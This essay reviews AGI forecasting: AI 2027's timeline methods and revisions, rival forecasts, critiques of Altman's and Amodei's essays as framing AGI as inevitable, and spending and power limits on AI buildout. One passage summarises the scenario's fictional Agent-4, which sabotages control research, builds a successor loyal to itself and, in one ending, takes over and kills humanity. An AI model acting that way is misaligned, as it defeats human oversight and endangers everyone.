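### What kept Moore's law going

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he revised this to every two years, and the doubling continued for decades. From the 1990s chipmakers published joint roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would require and when, so that suppliers of machines and materials could prepare in time. The roadmaps made Moore's law partly self-fulfilling, because a company that fell behind could expect its competitors to keep to the schedule.

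The steady doubling predicted by Moore's law also depended on a rapidly growing research workforce. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. That increase took place over about four decades, so the research effort doubled roughly every ten years.

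Fisher and Severini cite a broader estimate by Bloom's team that research productivity (progress per researcher) may be halving about every 13 years. They treat this as evidence against transformationalists. It does count against the idea that progress drives itself, but chips kept improving even as each researcher achieved less, because companies kept hiring more researchers. Such a trend can last as long as the effort behind it keeps growing.

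Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, applied the same reasoning to AI in an interview with Filan (2026) for *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. He said AI companies cannot keep increasing their staff and computing power at recent rates into the 2030s, so progress would slow if people still had to do most of the work. AI 2027 describes what might happen if the additional researchers were copies of an AI model.

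### From automated coding to superintelligence

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story by Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The four drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text before publication to make it more engaging. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that concentrates on building AI that can do AI research. The company passes four milestones in 2027.

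| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Do the best engineer's coding for AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the same for all the mental work in AI research | August |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research vastly better than the best human | November |
| Artificial superintelligence | Do every cognitive task much better than the best human | December |

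The steps follow quickly because each model speeds up work on the next. AI 2027 measures this with a "progress multiplier", the rate at which algorithms improve with AI's help divided by the rate people would achieve alone. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 4 when coding is fully automated, 10 in June 2027 and about 50 in September.

AI 2027 already accounts for bottlenecks in these numbers. In March, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but algorithms improve only four times faster because additional coding labour brings diminishing returns. In June, algorithms improve ten times faster, but overall progress is only about five times faster because roughly half of it comes from additional computing power, which grows at its usual rate.

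AI 2027 also assumes that progress has ceilings. Suppose that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year and that human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but the improvements would run out within 18 to 37 days. This is an S-curve of the kind Modis describes, lasting about a month. The scenario can therefore work without endless exponential growth, but it needs a ceiling far above human ability, and nobody has measured where the ceiling is.

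The rest of the story is about politics. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, which leaves China's leading AI company only a few months behind. By September OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, with goals of its own, and employees find signs that it is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. After a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to keep racing or slow down.

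In the "race" ending, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, the AIs gradually come to run the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and people stay in control. The authors considered the race ending more likely.

### How the authors reached 2027

The date started as a judgement. In 2024 Kokotajlo thought that AI models were already good at most things except long projects, which require them to notice their own mistakes and change their approach, and that a few more rounds of much larger training might fix this. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025) later set out two calculations for estimating when a superhuman coder would arrive. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed independent estimates.

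One method extends a trend found by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the best model's horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.5 months, but disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic estimated about a month and a half of work, while Lifland estimated ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones.

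They also had to decide whether the doublings would speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doubling, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to a slowdown. The table shows how much difference this makes, counting 2,000 working hours in a year and leaving out the model's smaller adjustments.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
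|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

In the accelerating version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on. Infinitely many of them therefore fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. This small change in the assumed shape of the trend makes the horizon infinite in December 2028, on the same day that the steady version reaches 250 hours.

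Lifland has two arguments for acceleration. First, he told Filan that AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of any length, so its horizon must become infinite at some point, which a steady exponential never does. Second, he thinks that a worker who can complete a hundred-year project needs few new skills for a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many. The first argument supports acceleration at some point, but not necessarily by 2027. The second is an intuition, and Lifland admitted that he had trouble stating it rigorously. He also said that his belief in eventual acceleration does not depend much on past data, and that setting the shape of the curve is one of the method's biggest weaknesses. Like the early part of Modis's curves, the horizon data do not reveal a later bend, though here the bend would be upwards.

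The trend itself has held up reasonably well. Filan put the latest 50%-success horizon at about 14 hours, and Lifland thought it had been around two hours a year earlier. These rough figures imply a doubling about every 4.3 months. But METR's tasks were by then becoming too easy to measure the best models, so this evidence is running out. The AI Futures Project conceded in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start".

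The other method begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with scores from human experts. Lifland and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the best AI scores, guessing that its ceiling was around 2.0. They expected AI to reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, in 2026, though moving the ceiling by 0.25 moved that date by about half a year. They then estimated how many more months AI would take to get from these short, self-contained tasks to real work at an AI company.

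Those additional months are mostly expert guesses. Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large bodies of code, 6 for working without ready-made feedback and 5.5 for problems nobody had thought of. His median guesses for all the gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress, and FutureSearch's to about 75. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives one reason for caution, which is that a team of agents still has to decide which approach to try first, divide the work and fit the results together. A mistake in the code that calculated how much AI would speed up its own development also brought the model's median forward by about nine months.

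After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. In all the models, 2027 was still among the most likely years. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, and a long tail of late dates can pull the median well past the peak. So 2027 could be the single most likely year even though he thought a superhuman coder was more likely to arrive after it.

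The scenario kept its date partly for practical reasons. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the writing began but had slipped to 2028 by publication. Scott Alexander's post announcing the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland told Filan that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

### The authors' revisions

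The authors have changed their forecasts several times since. The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was at least a 50% chance of AGI. The dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and the group's next update. They define AGI strictly here, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

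| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 authors had delayed their timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, they had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. The group replied that it had never been confident about 2027, and that the reports compared the most likely year in its old forecast with a different statistic from a new model. Its forecasts had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied. The complaint is fair, though the group had put 2027 in the scenario's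 title and admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

The forecasts then moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes more than one and a half doublings, so his impression of one model can move the date by half a year.

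FutureSearch had expected later dates because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. By its account, the authors drifted towards its position during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" in early 2026. These swings show that a median quoted without its range suggests more precision than the forecasters have. The forecasts are not worthless for that reason, since people should change their minds when the evidence changes.

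In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two methods, one based on the revenue of the leading AI company and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. At that rate, the part above 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. With a current uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo took as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

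All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same few people chose the numbers for each method. The uplift figures also depend heavily on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much faster AI made them, and the authors think employees probably exaggerate. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, thought the model's forecast was too certain and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

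The scenario has been a fairly good guide to the technology. In August the group estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed, and it judged the early-2026 chapter on automated coding very accurate. The political predictions were less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, as the scenario has it doing in mid-2026, and the survey the group had chosen to track public concern about AI showed no increase. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was also better on technology than on politics. This weakness matters because the endings of AI 2027 depend mainly on politics.

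### Where other forecasters stand

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also moved his forecast earlier, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. That progress is strong evidence for research whose results a computer can check. But Patel's date also depends on AI becoming good at choosing which experiments are worth running, which is harder to check.

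The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. These dates are not directly comparable with Patel's, because an AI could match the best experts years before it took over every job, especially if its use spread slowly. But they reflect a real disagreement about what test results mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to come late, if they think the scores are weak evidence of how close it is. It cites the difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company Erdil co-founded, as an example.

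Anthropic predicted that very powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, a forecast that will be testable soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected the prediction to be clearly false by the middle of that year, but noted that Anthropic had not made clear how likely it considered this outcome. Without a stated probability, readers cannot tell from a missed date whether the forecaster was badly wrong or had named a date that was merely possible.

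Expert surveys draw on more people than individual forecasts do, but their results depend on who answers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom relied on surveys to conclude that human-level machine intelligence would probably come by mid-century. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of the people invited responded, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators ran. People who consider AGI a serious subject are presumably more willing to answer questions about it. Suppose half of 1,000 experts expect AGI soon, and 45% of that half reply, compared with 17% of the others. The response rate is then 31%, and 73% of the replies come from people who expect AGI soon.

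Selection can also work in the opposite direction, since a survey of established academics may under-represent people who left universities for AI companies. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, included a survey in a panel report published in early 2025, and 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Journalists and critics still quote the figure, but it predates GPT-6 Astra, the proofs of 2026 and the spread of automated coding.

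Those results do not quite refute it, because the question was about current approaches, and developers have since changed their methods as well as their scale, for example by training models extensively to reason before they answer. Experts also do not agree that AGI has arrived. But anyone who took the 76% to mean that AI was about to stall was wrong. Fisher and Severini report an argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu that a system which learns from human behaviour will not do better than humans. That has proved wrong in mathematics, but Acemoglu was mainly concerned with work where nobody can easily say what a good result is, and his argument may still have some force there.

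### A scenario with a choice in it

AI 2027 is an unlikely example of technological determinism because its plot splits into two branches, and what happens to humanity depends on a vote. Its authors say the scenario is not a recommendation and that they don't endorse many of the choices in either branch, though they think slowing down is better than racing. Lifland told Filan that they added a second ending partly because a single one might make them seem more certain than they were.

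Superintelligence arrives in both endings of AI 2027, whichever way the committee votes. The committee can affect only how carefully OpenBrain proceeds, and it votes after AI has overtaken every human researcher. Before then, China makes overtures about an arms control treaty, but no treaty follows. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People make decisions both when they invent something and when they use it, but the characters in AI 2027 have a real choice only about use.

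Jedlička argues that a scenario can be determinist in its method, whatever its writers believe, if it extends technical trends and has society merely react. He objects mainly to scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI, which he says include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposition that would probably arise. This objection applies only partly to AI 2027, which Jedlička cites as a scenario that takes conflict between America and China seriously. AI 2027 includes street protests, a hostile Congress and foreign leaders demanding a pause, but in the race ending none of this opposition changes the outcome.

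The way people write scenarios contributes to the problem. Lifland explained that if a writer picks the likeliest event for each month, too few surprising things happen. An upheaval with a 3% chance each month never appears in such a scenario, although it has about a 52% chance of happening within two years (1 − 0.97²⁴). AI 2027 tried to correct for this, but Lifland thinks it did not go far enough. Technical trends survive this method because they are smooth, while strikes, scandals, elections and treaties are the events most likely to be left out. A scenario can therefore look determinist even if its writers think politics matters a great deal.

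Lifland also said that they spent some time trying to write an ending with a longer and safer slowdown, but gave up because the geopolitics it required seemed unrealistic. This is evidence of what four well-informed people found plausible in early 2025, but it does not show that a longer slowdown was impossible. In July 2026 the group published a plan to delay superintelligence to 2040, which it presented as a proposal rather than a forecast.

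In AI 2027, the technology industry and the intelligence agencies insist that AGI is inevitable, and Congress does not believe them. Its authors hold a version of this view themselves. In January 2026 they wrote that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built", and Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised their plan for 2040 as saying that people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it. They are therefore determinists about the arrival of AGI and superintelligence, but not about the timing or what happens afterwards.

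Lifland and colleagues' calculations support only a conditional claim. They stated in 2025 that their forecast assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown. But in August 2026 they acknowledged that their published materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical delays, that they had not thought much about it, and that some of them had been assuming the opposite. Their forecasts now explicitly assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is an improvement, but a forecast made on that condition cannot support their belief that AGI will eventually arrive whatever governments do.

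The belief that AGI is inevitable may affect what governments decide. Fisher and Severini warn that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was. AI 2027 has had powerful readers, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. It is hard to predict what such readers will take from the scenario. Its committee hesitates to slow down because its Chinese rival is only two months behind. An official could conclude from this either that the two countries need a treaty or that America needs a bigger lead.

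## Presenting AGI as inevitable: the 2024 essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, unlike the forecasters behind AI 2027, run companies that sell AI models. In the autumn of 2024 each published an essay on his personal website about the future that advanced AI would bring. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* appeared on 23 September and is about a thousand words long (Cyzone's *Sam Altman最新雄文* reprints it in full). Altman looks forward to a personal team of AI experts for everyone, virtual tutors for children and eventually a repaired climate and a space colony. He thinks superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away, and adds that "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there". The phrase "a few thousand days" sounds more exact than it is, since two thousand days from publication is March 2030 and five thousand is June 2038.

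A few weeks later, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long as Altman's essay. He finds the term AGI imprecise and full of hype, so he writes about "powerful AI" or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" instead. He assumes for the sake of argument that it arrives reasonably soon, and asks what could happen in the five to ten years after that if everything goes right. He expects 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in that time, which might be enough to eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to 150.

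Amodei avoided the term AGI, but critics still accused him of making it look inevitable, because they object to the story he tells more than to the word.

### Imaginaries and expectations

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, makes the most detailed version of this charge, using the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who introduced the term, applied it only to shared visions of a desirable future that institutions support. They mostly studied governments, such as the US government, which promoted nuclear power under the slogan "Atoms for Peace". Unlike a forecast, an imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live. Once it is well established, people stop noticing its assumptions, and the future it describes starts to look like the only possible one.

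Barkett combines this with the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about a technology affect what people do now and how some promises become self-fulfilling, as the chip industry's roadmaps partly did. A chief executive's essay can both present an imaginary and raise expectations, because its specific technical claims make the grand vision more believable.

But an imaginary has to be shared, and two essays cannot show that anybody shares it. Barkett accepts this and treats the essays as attempts to establish an imaginary. A 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, summarised in Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), provides better evidence that one is shared. It found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. So something like this imaginary probably exists, but governments were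 already promoting it two years before Altman and Amodei wrote.

### Barkett's four moves

Barkett finds four rhetorical moves that the essays share. One is to reject the role of prophet and then make prophecies anyway. Amodei explains that he has said little about AI's benefits partly to avoid grandiosity. He is put off by AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", but then predicts the defeat of most diseases. Barkett argues that this is not ordinary caution, which would have narrowed the claims that follow.

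The evidence that Altman does the same is thin. Barkett cites only Altman's admission that the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive story", in which Altman concedes a risk but does not disown anything. Altman's remark that the future will be "so bright that no one can do it justice" would have been a better example, since he makes it while describing that future.

Both authors also present AGI as the next step in history. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and says the path there is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". To Barkett, a path implies a destination that existed before anyone set out. Altman's three-word history of the technology, "deep learning worked", likewise sounds like a fact of nature. But Altman immediately expands it to a fifteen-word version, which Barkett does not quote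 and which ends "and we dedicated increasing resources to it". That phrase describes a decision, though Altman does not say who made it.

The matching quotation from Amodei is "this is where humanity was already headed". The passage is about moral progress. "This" means the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values, which Amodei thinks AI could help people reach sooner, and he qualifies even that with "If not inevitably". Barkett overlooks a much more damaging line near the start of the essay, where Amodei writes that the basic development of AI, along with many of its benefits, "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)", because powerful market forces drive it.

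Altman's essay best fits the pattern of mentioning a risk and then making it part of an optimistic story. He accepts that AI may change the labour market significantly, but writes "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. He does not mention workers who lose their jobs before the new prosperity arrives.

Amodei is a harder case because he lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and a shortage of data. Barkett thinks the list mainly serves to make optimistic numbers look calculated, and Amodei does entertain the idea, which he calls "perhaps absurd-sounding", that AI could produce 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. But he is very sceptical that it could produce 100 years of progress in one. Researchers can run many experiments at once, but they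 cannot make cells grow much faster, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. His limits therefore do rule something out, as Barkett says real caution should.

Barkett misreads these figures as ranging from 10 to 1,000 times the normal speed. A thousand years of progress in five to ten years is 100 to 200 times the normal speed. Barkett also quotes Amodei as writing "maybe 1000x" and "quasi-religious", but neither phrase is in his essay. These errors are small, but they matter more than usual because the study relies entirely on close reading.

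Finally, Barkett argues that Altman and Amodei imply that their companies are indispensable, largely through the word "we". Altman writes that "we need to drive down the cost of compute and make it abundant", where "we" could mean humanity or OpenAI. He warns that AI will otherwise become a resource "that wars get fought over". Amodei's closing line, "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real", is equally ambiguous about who "we" are.

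Barkett points out that neither author mentions revenue or investors. But almost any essay by the head of an AI company would meet this test, because he is advertising the company if he names it and implying that the future depends on it if he doesn't.

### Where the essays leave room for choice

Both authors state conditions, though not about the same things.

| Question | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
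| Will it arrive? | "I'm confident we'll get there" | "when (or if) it will arrive" |
| Will poorer people benefit? | Only if "we" build enough infrastructure | Rapid catch-up growth is "not what happens by default" |
| Will democracy win? | Not discussed | Its triumph is "perhaps not even likely" |

Amodei's conditions considerably weaken the part of the charge that concerns what happens after powerful AI arrives. Barkett takes Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" to mean that AI will make the victory of liberal democracy permanent. But Amodei wrote that this "could optimistically" follow if a coalition of democracies gained and kept a lead in AI. He sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy by its nature, and says people will have to fight for that outcome.

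Altman's conditions are a weaker answer to the charge. He wants people to "act wisely but with conviction", which is advice about how to proceed. His condition about infrastructure affects who can use AI, not whether superintelligence arrives, and meeting it would also benefit OpenAI.

Neither essay treats not building the technology as a serious option. Amodei expects that only AI's own risks might derail it, and he does not consider that voters might stop it deliberately. This is odd, because he cites nuclear power, where something similar happened. He observes that individuals nearly always adopt new technologies in the end, and that collective political decisions tend to be behind the cases where a technology is really held back. He regards this as a loss and attributes it to regulation or misplaced fears. A critic could use the same example to show that a society can turn down a powerful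 technology.

Barkett is largely right that Altman and Amodei treat the arrival of advanced AI as settled, but wrong that Amodei treats its consequences as settled too. AI 2027 likewise treats the arrival as settled and the consequences as open. Either man's views could also change after the essays were published, and in November 2026 Altman joined Brockman in proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

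Barkett argues that competitors with different cultures have reasons to offer different visions, so the resemblance between the essays must be partly due to the companies' shared position at the frontier of AI. Two essays are weak evidence for this, especially since Amodei published his within weeks after Altman's and had worked at OpenAI before founding Anthropic. Both companies also benefit when investors believe in AI as a whole, which Barkett concedes could make a common story a rational choice. Comparing the essays with visions from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as Barkett suggests for future research, would be a better test.

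The study also has no evidence about how readers took the essays, though press reactions provide a little. The journalist Morris (2024) kept Altman's hedge in the headline *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) noted that AI still made things up and cost a great deal to run. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, wondered whether Altman had timed the essay to help OpenAI close a funding round of more than $6 billion. Even the newsletter Faster, Please!, which favours faster technological growth, called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, its response to the sequel he published in June 2025. Professional commentators are not typical readers, but these ones readily recognised Altman's commercial interest.

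### Who gains from the story

Barkett argues that two chief executives, Altman and Amodei, should not decide what the future looks like for everyone else, whether or not they are right about AGI. Other critics go further and say that presenting AGI as inevitable mainly benefits the people who do so.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". The reasoning is that if one company does not build AGI, another will, so there is no point in holding any of them back. This gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI systems affect their citizens. The institute's best example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He dismissed the climate costs of data centres, which can be measured, on the grounds that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway and that AGI,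 which nobody has defined, has the best chance of doing it.

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that AGI helps technology leaders raise billions and avoid accountability. They say promises of AGI helped motivate two policies. The first is Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project announced at a press conference with President Trump in January 2025. The investor Masayoshi Son said there that "AGI is coming very, very soon", which is fairly good evidence for their claim about Stargate. The second is a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed that spring and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove in July. Hanna and Bender do not trace the ban to anything anyone said about AGI.

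*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the vagueness of the AGI promise helps it raise money. Ordinary hype is usually about a particular product and collapses if the product disappoints, whereas "deep hype" is about the transformation of civilisation at some unspecified date, as in Altman's "few thousand days". There is therefore never a date by which investors can say it has failed. Vagueness also lets investors with different hopes back the same company. Venture capital funds are used to backing unprofitable companies that might grow enormously, and they encourage founders to overpromise. A visible success such as ChatGPT then makes the larger promise more believable, which brings in more money.

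In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion, with AGI research as a stated purpose. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, no private technology start-up had ever raised so much in a single round. It is hard to know how much of the money the promise of AGI attracted, because OpenAI also had a very popular product. *Deep Hype* is a theoretical paper and does not try to separate the two effects. It also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, and says that belief in AGI often drives investment without "delivering tangible progress".

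That was a doubtful description in 2025 and is plainly wrong now. Since then, general-purpose models have solved open mathematical problems and designed working proteins. The AI Now Institute made a similar mistake when it endorsed the view that AI can only "reflect, compress, even remix" what people have already made. The critics' political argument does not need these claims, because a government can neglect a technology's present harms whether or not the technology works.

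The AI Now Institute also gives a historical example that complicates the idea of self-fulfilling expectations. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping for general advances in AI and worried that Japan would get there first. Despite this belief and funding, the programme failed even by its own standards. Expectations can bring a technology forward if the money they attract is enough to develop it, but a confident essay can't establish that it is.

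### Motives and forecasts

Altman had an obvious interest in predicting that AI would keep getting better as companies spent more on it, and so far it has. His interest is a good reason to check his claims and to give little weight to his stated confidence, but it does not show whether the claims are true.

People with no stake in AI companies have made similar forecasts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments stop its development, so it has no reason to want OpenAI to raise more money. Gubrud expected advanced AI early this century and was arguing for arms control. Shane Legg did have a stake, because he had recently co-founded DeepMind when he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. But he made that forecast in 2011, long before the present boom, and his date is close to Kokotajlo's latest median.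 Disinterested people can still be wrong, and MIRI depends on donors who share its fears, but the need to raise investment cannot be the whole explanation for these forecasts.

The AI Now Institute answers that people who warn of catastrophe also help the industry, by making flawed systems sound all-powerful and encouraging the idea of an arms race with China. This does happen, but warnings have also prompted regulation. Oldenburg and Papyshev see the influence of such fears in Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies catastrophic risks among other things, and in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to trigger regulation. Their evidence is mostly that the policies resemble the ideas, and they say they do not know how the ideas reached policymakers.

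Oldenburg and Papyshev would call MIRI determinist because it considers disaster almost certain without drastic action. They say the same of Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and even of the Distributed AI Research Institute, a group critical of the industry, because it expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist. This stretches the term too far. "It will happen unless we act" is a conditional forecast, and the people who make it usually hope to prevent what they predict. If that were determinism, almost any warning would count as determinist. Altman comes closer to determinism, since he sets no condition when he writes "I'm confident we'll get there."

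Expecting AI to become very powerful does not commit a government to one policy either. Biden's order treated growing computing power as a reason for oversight. The Trump administration's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI treated AI progress as a race that the country had to win. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that both orders were based on the assumption that AI will keep advancing along a predictable path.

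## Chips, power and money: what the building of AI depends on

AI can keep advancing predictably only if companies can keep buying the chips, electricity and buildings that larger models need. Some people who reject forecasts that give a date for AGI expect one of these to run out. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) mentions Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who denies that AGI will ever arrive. Dettmers argued in 2025 that computing is a physical process and that the hardware improvements behind recent progress are nearly exhausted. The data centres that companies built and ordered in 2025 and 2026 are a good test of this argument, because they needed more of every resource at once.

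### More than $3 trillion in commitments

By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count summarised in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. About $1.3 trillion is for future lease payments, and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases, such as equipment, construction and energy. Alphabet's commitments total over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what they were a year earlier. Meta's total over $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that have not yet started, the longest of which run for 30 years.

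The total is only a rough measure of spending on AI. It includes some of Meta's consumer hardware and the fees that Alphabet and Amazon pay for content, but leaves out existing leases and debts. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley reached a similar figure in August for a different group of seven companies, and counted another $770 billion in debts and leases already on those companies' balance sheets.

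Annual spending is easier to compare. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion on capital investments in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). The expected total for 2026 is $745 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). Fortune's October figures are about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta.

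Shareholders had already objected to smaller sums. In February, when Amazon planned to spend $200 billion and Alphabet up to $185 billion, the four companies lost more than $660 billion in market value after announcing their results and plans, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans anyway. Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world, now have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more than their businesses bring in. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative before theirs, and the company expects it to be positive again by 2028.

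### Electricity

The power that a training run draws depends on how many calculations it needs, how efficient the chips are and how long the run lasts. A run of C calculations over T seconds, on chips that do η calculations per joule of energy, draws

P = C / (η · T) watts.

If C grows by a factor of g each year, η grows by a factor of e and T stays the same, power demand grows by a factor of g/e. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts g at 5 for frontier language models. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so e is about 1.4. Power demand would then grow by a factor of 5/1.4, or about 3.6, each year.

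In practice, power has grown by about 2.2 times a year, partly because companies have made training runs longer. If the length of a run, T, grows by a factor d, power grows by g/(e·d). In a white paper written with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI found that runs had been lengthening by 26 to 50% a year. It expects them to lengthen by 10 to 20% a year from now on, since many runs already last more than 100 days and developers want to try new ideas sooner than that.

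The largest planned AI data centre by power is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing hardware will be able to draw 2,263 megawatts (MW) when the site is finished in the second quarter of 2028. The table shows when a single training run would need all of that power, starting from a run that drew 100 MW in mid-2025.

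| Assumption | Yearly growth in power | Run needs all of Fairwater |
|---|---|---|
| g = 5, e = 1.4, run length fixed | 3.6× | December 2027 |
| g = 5, e = 1.4, runs 15% longer each year | 3.1× | Spring 2028 |
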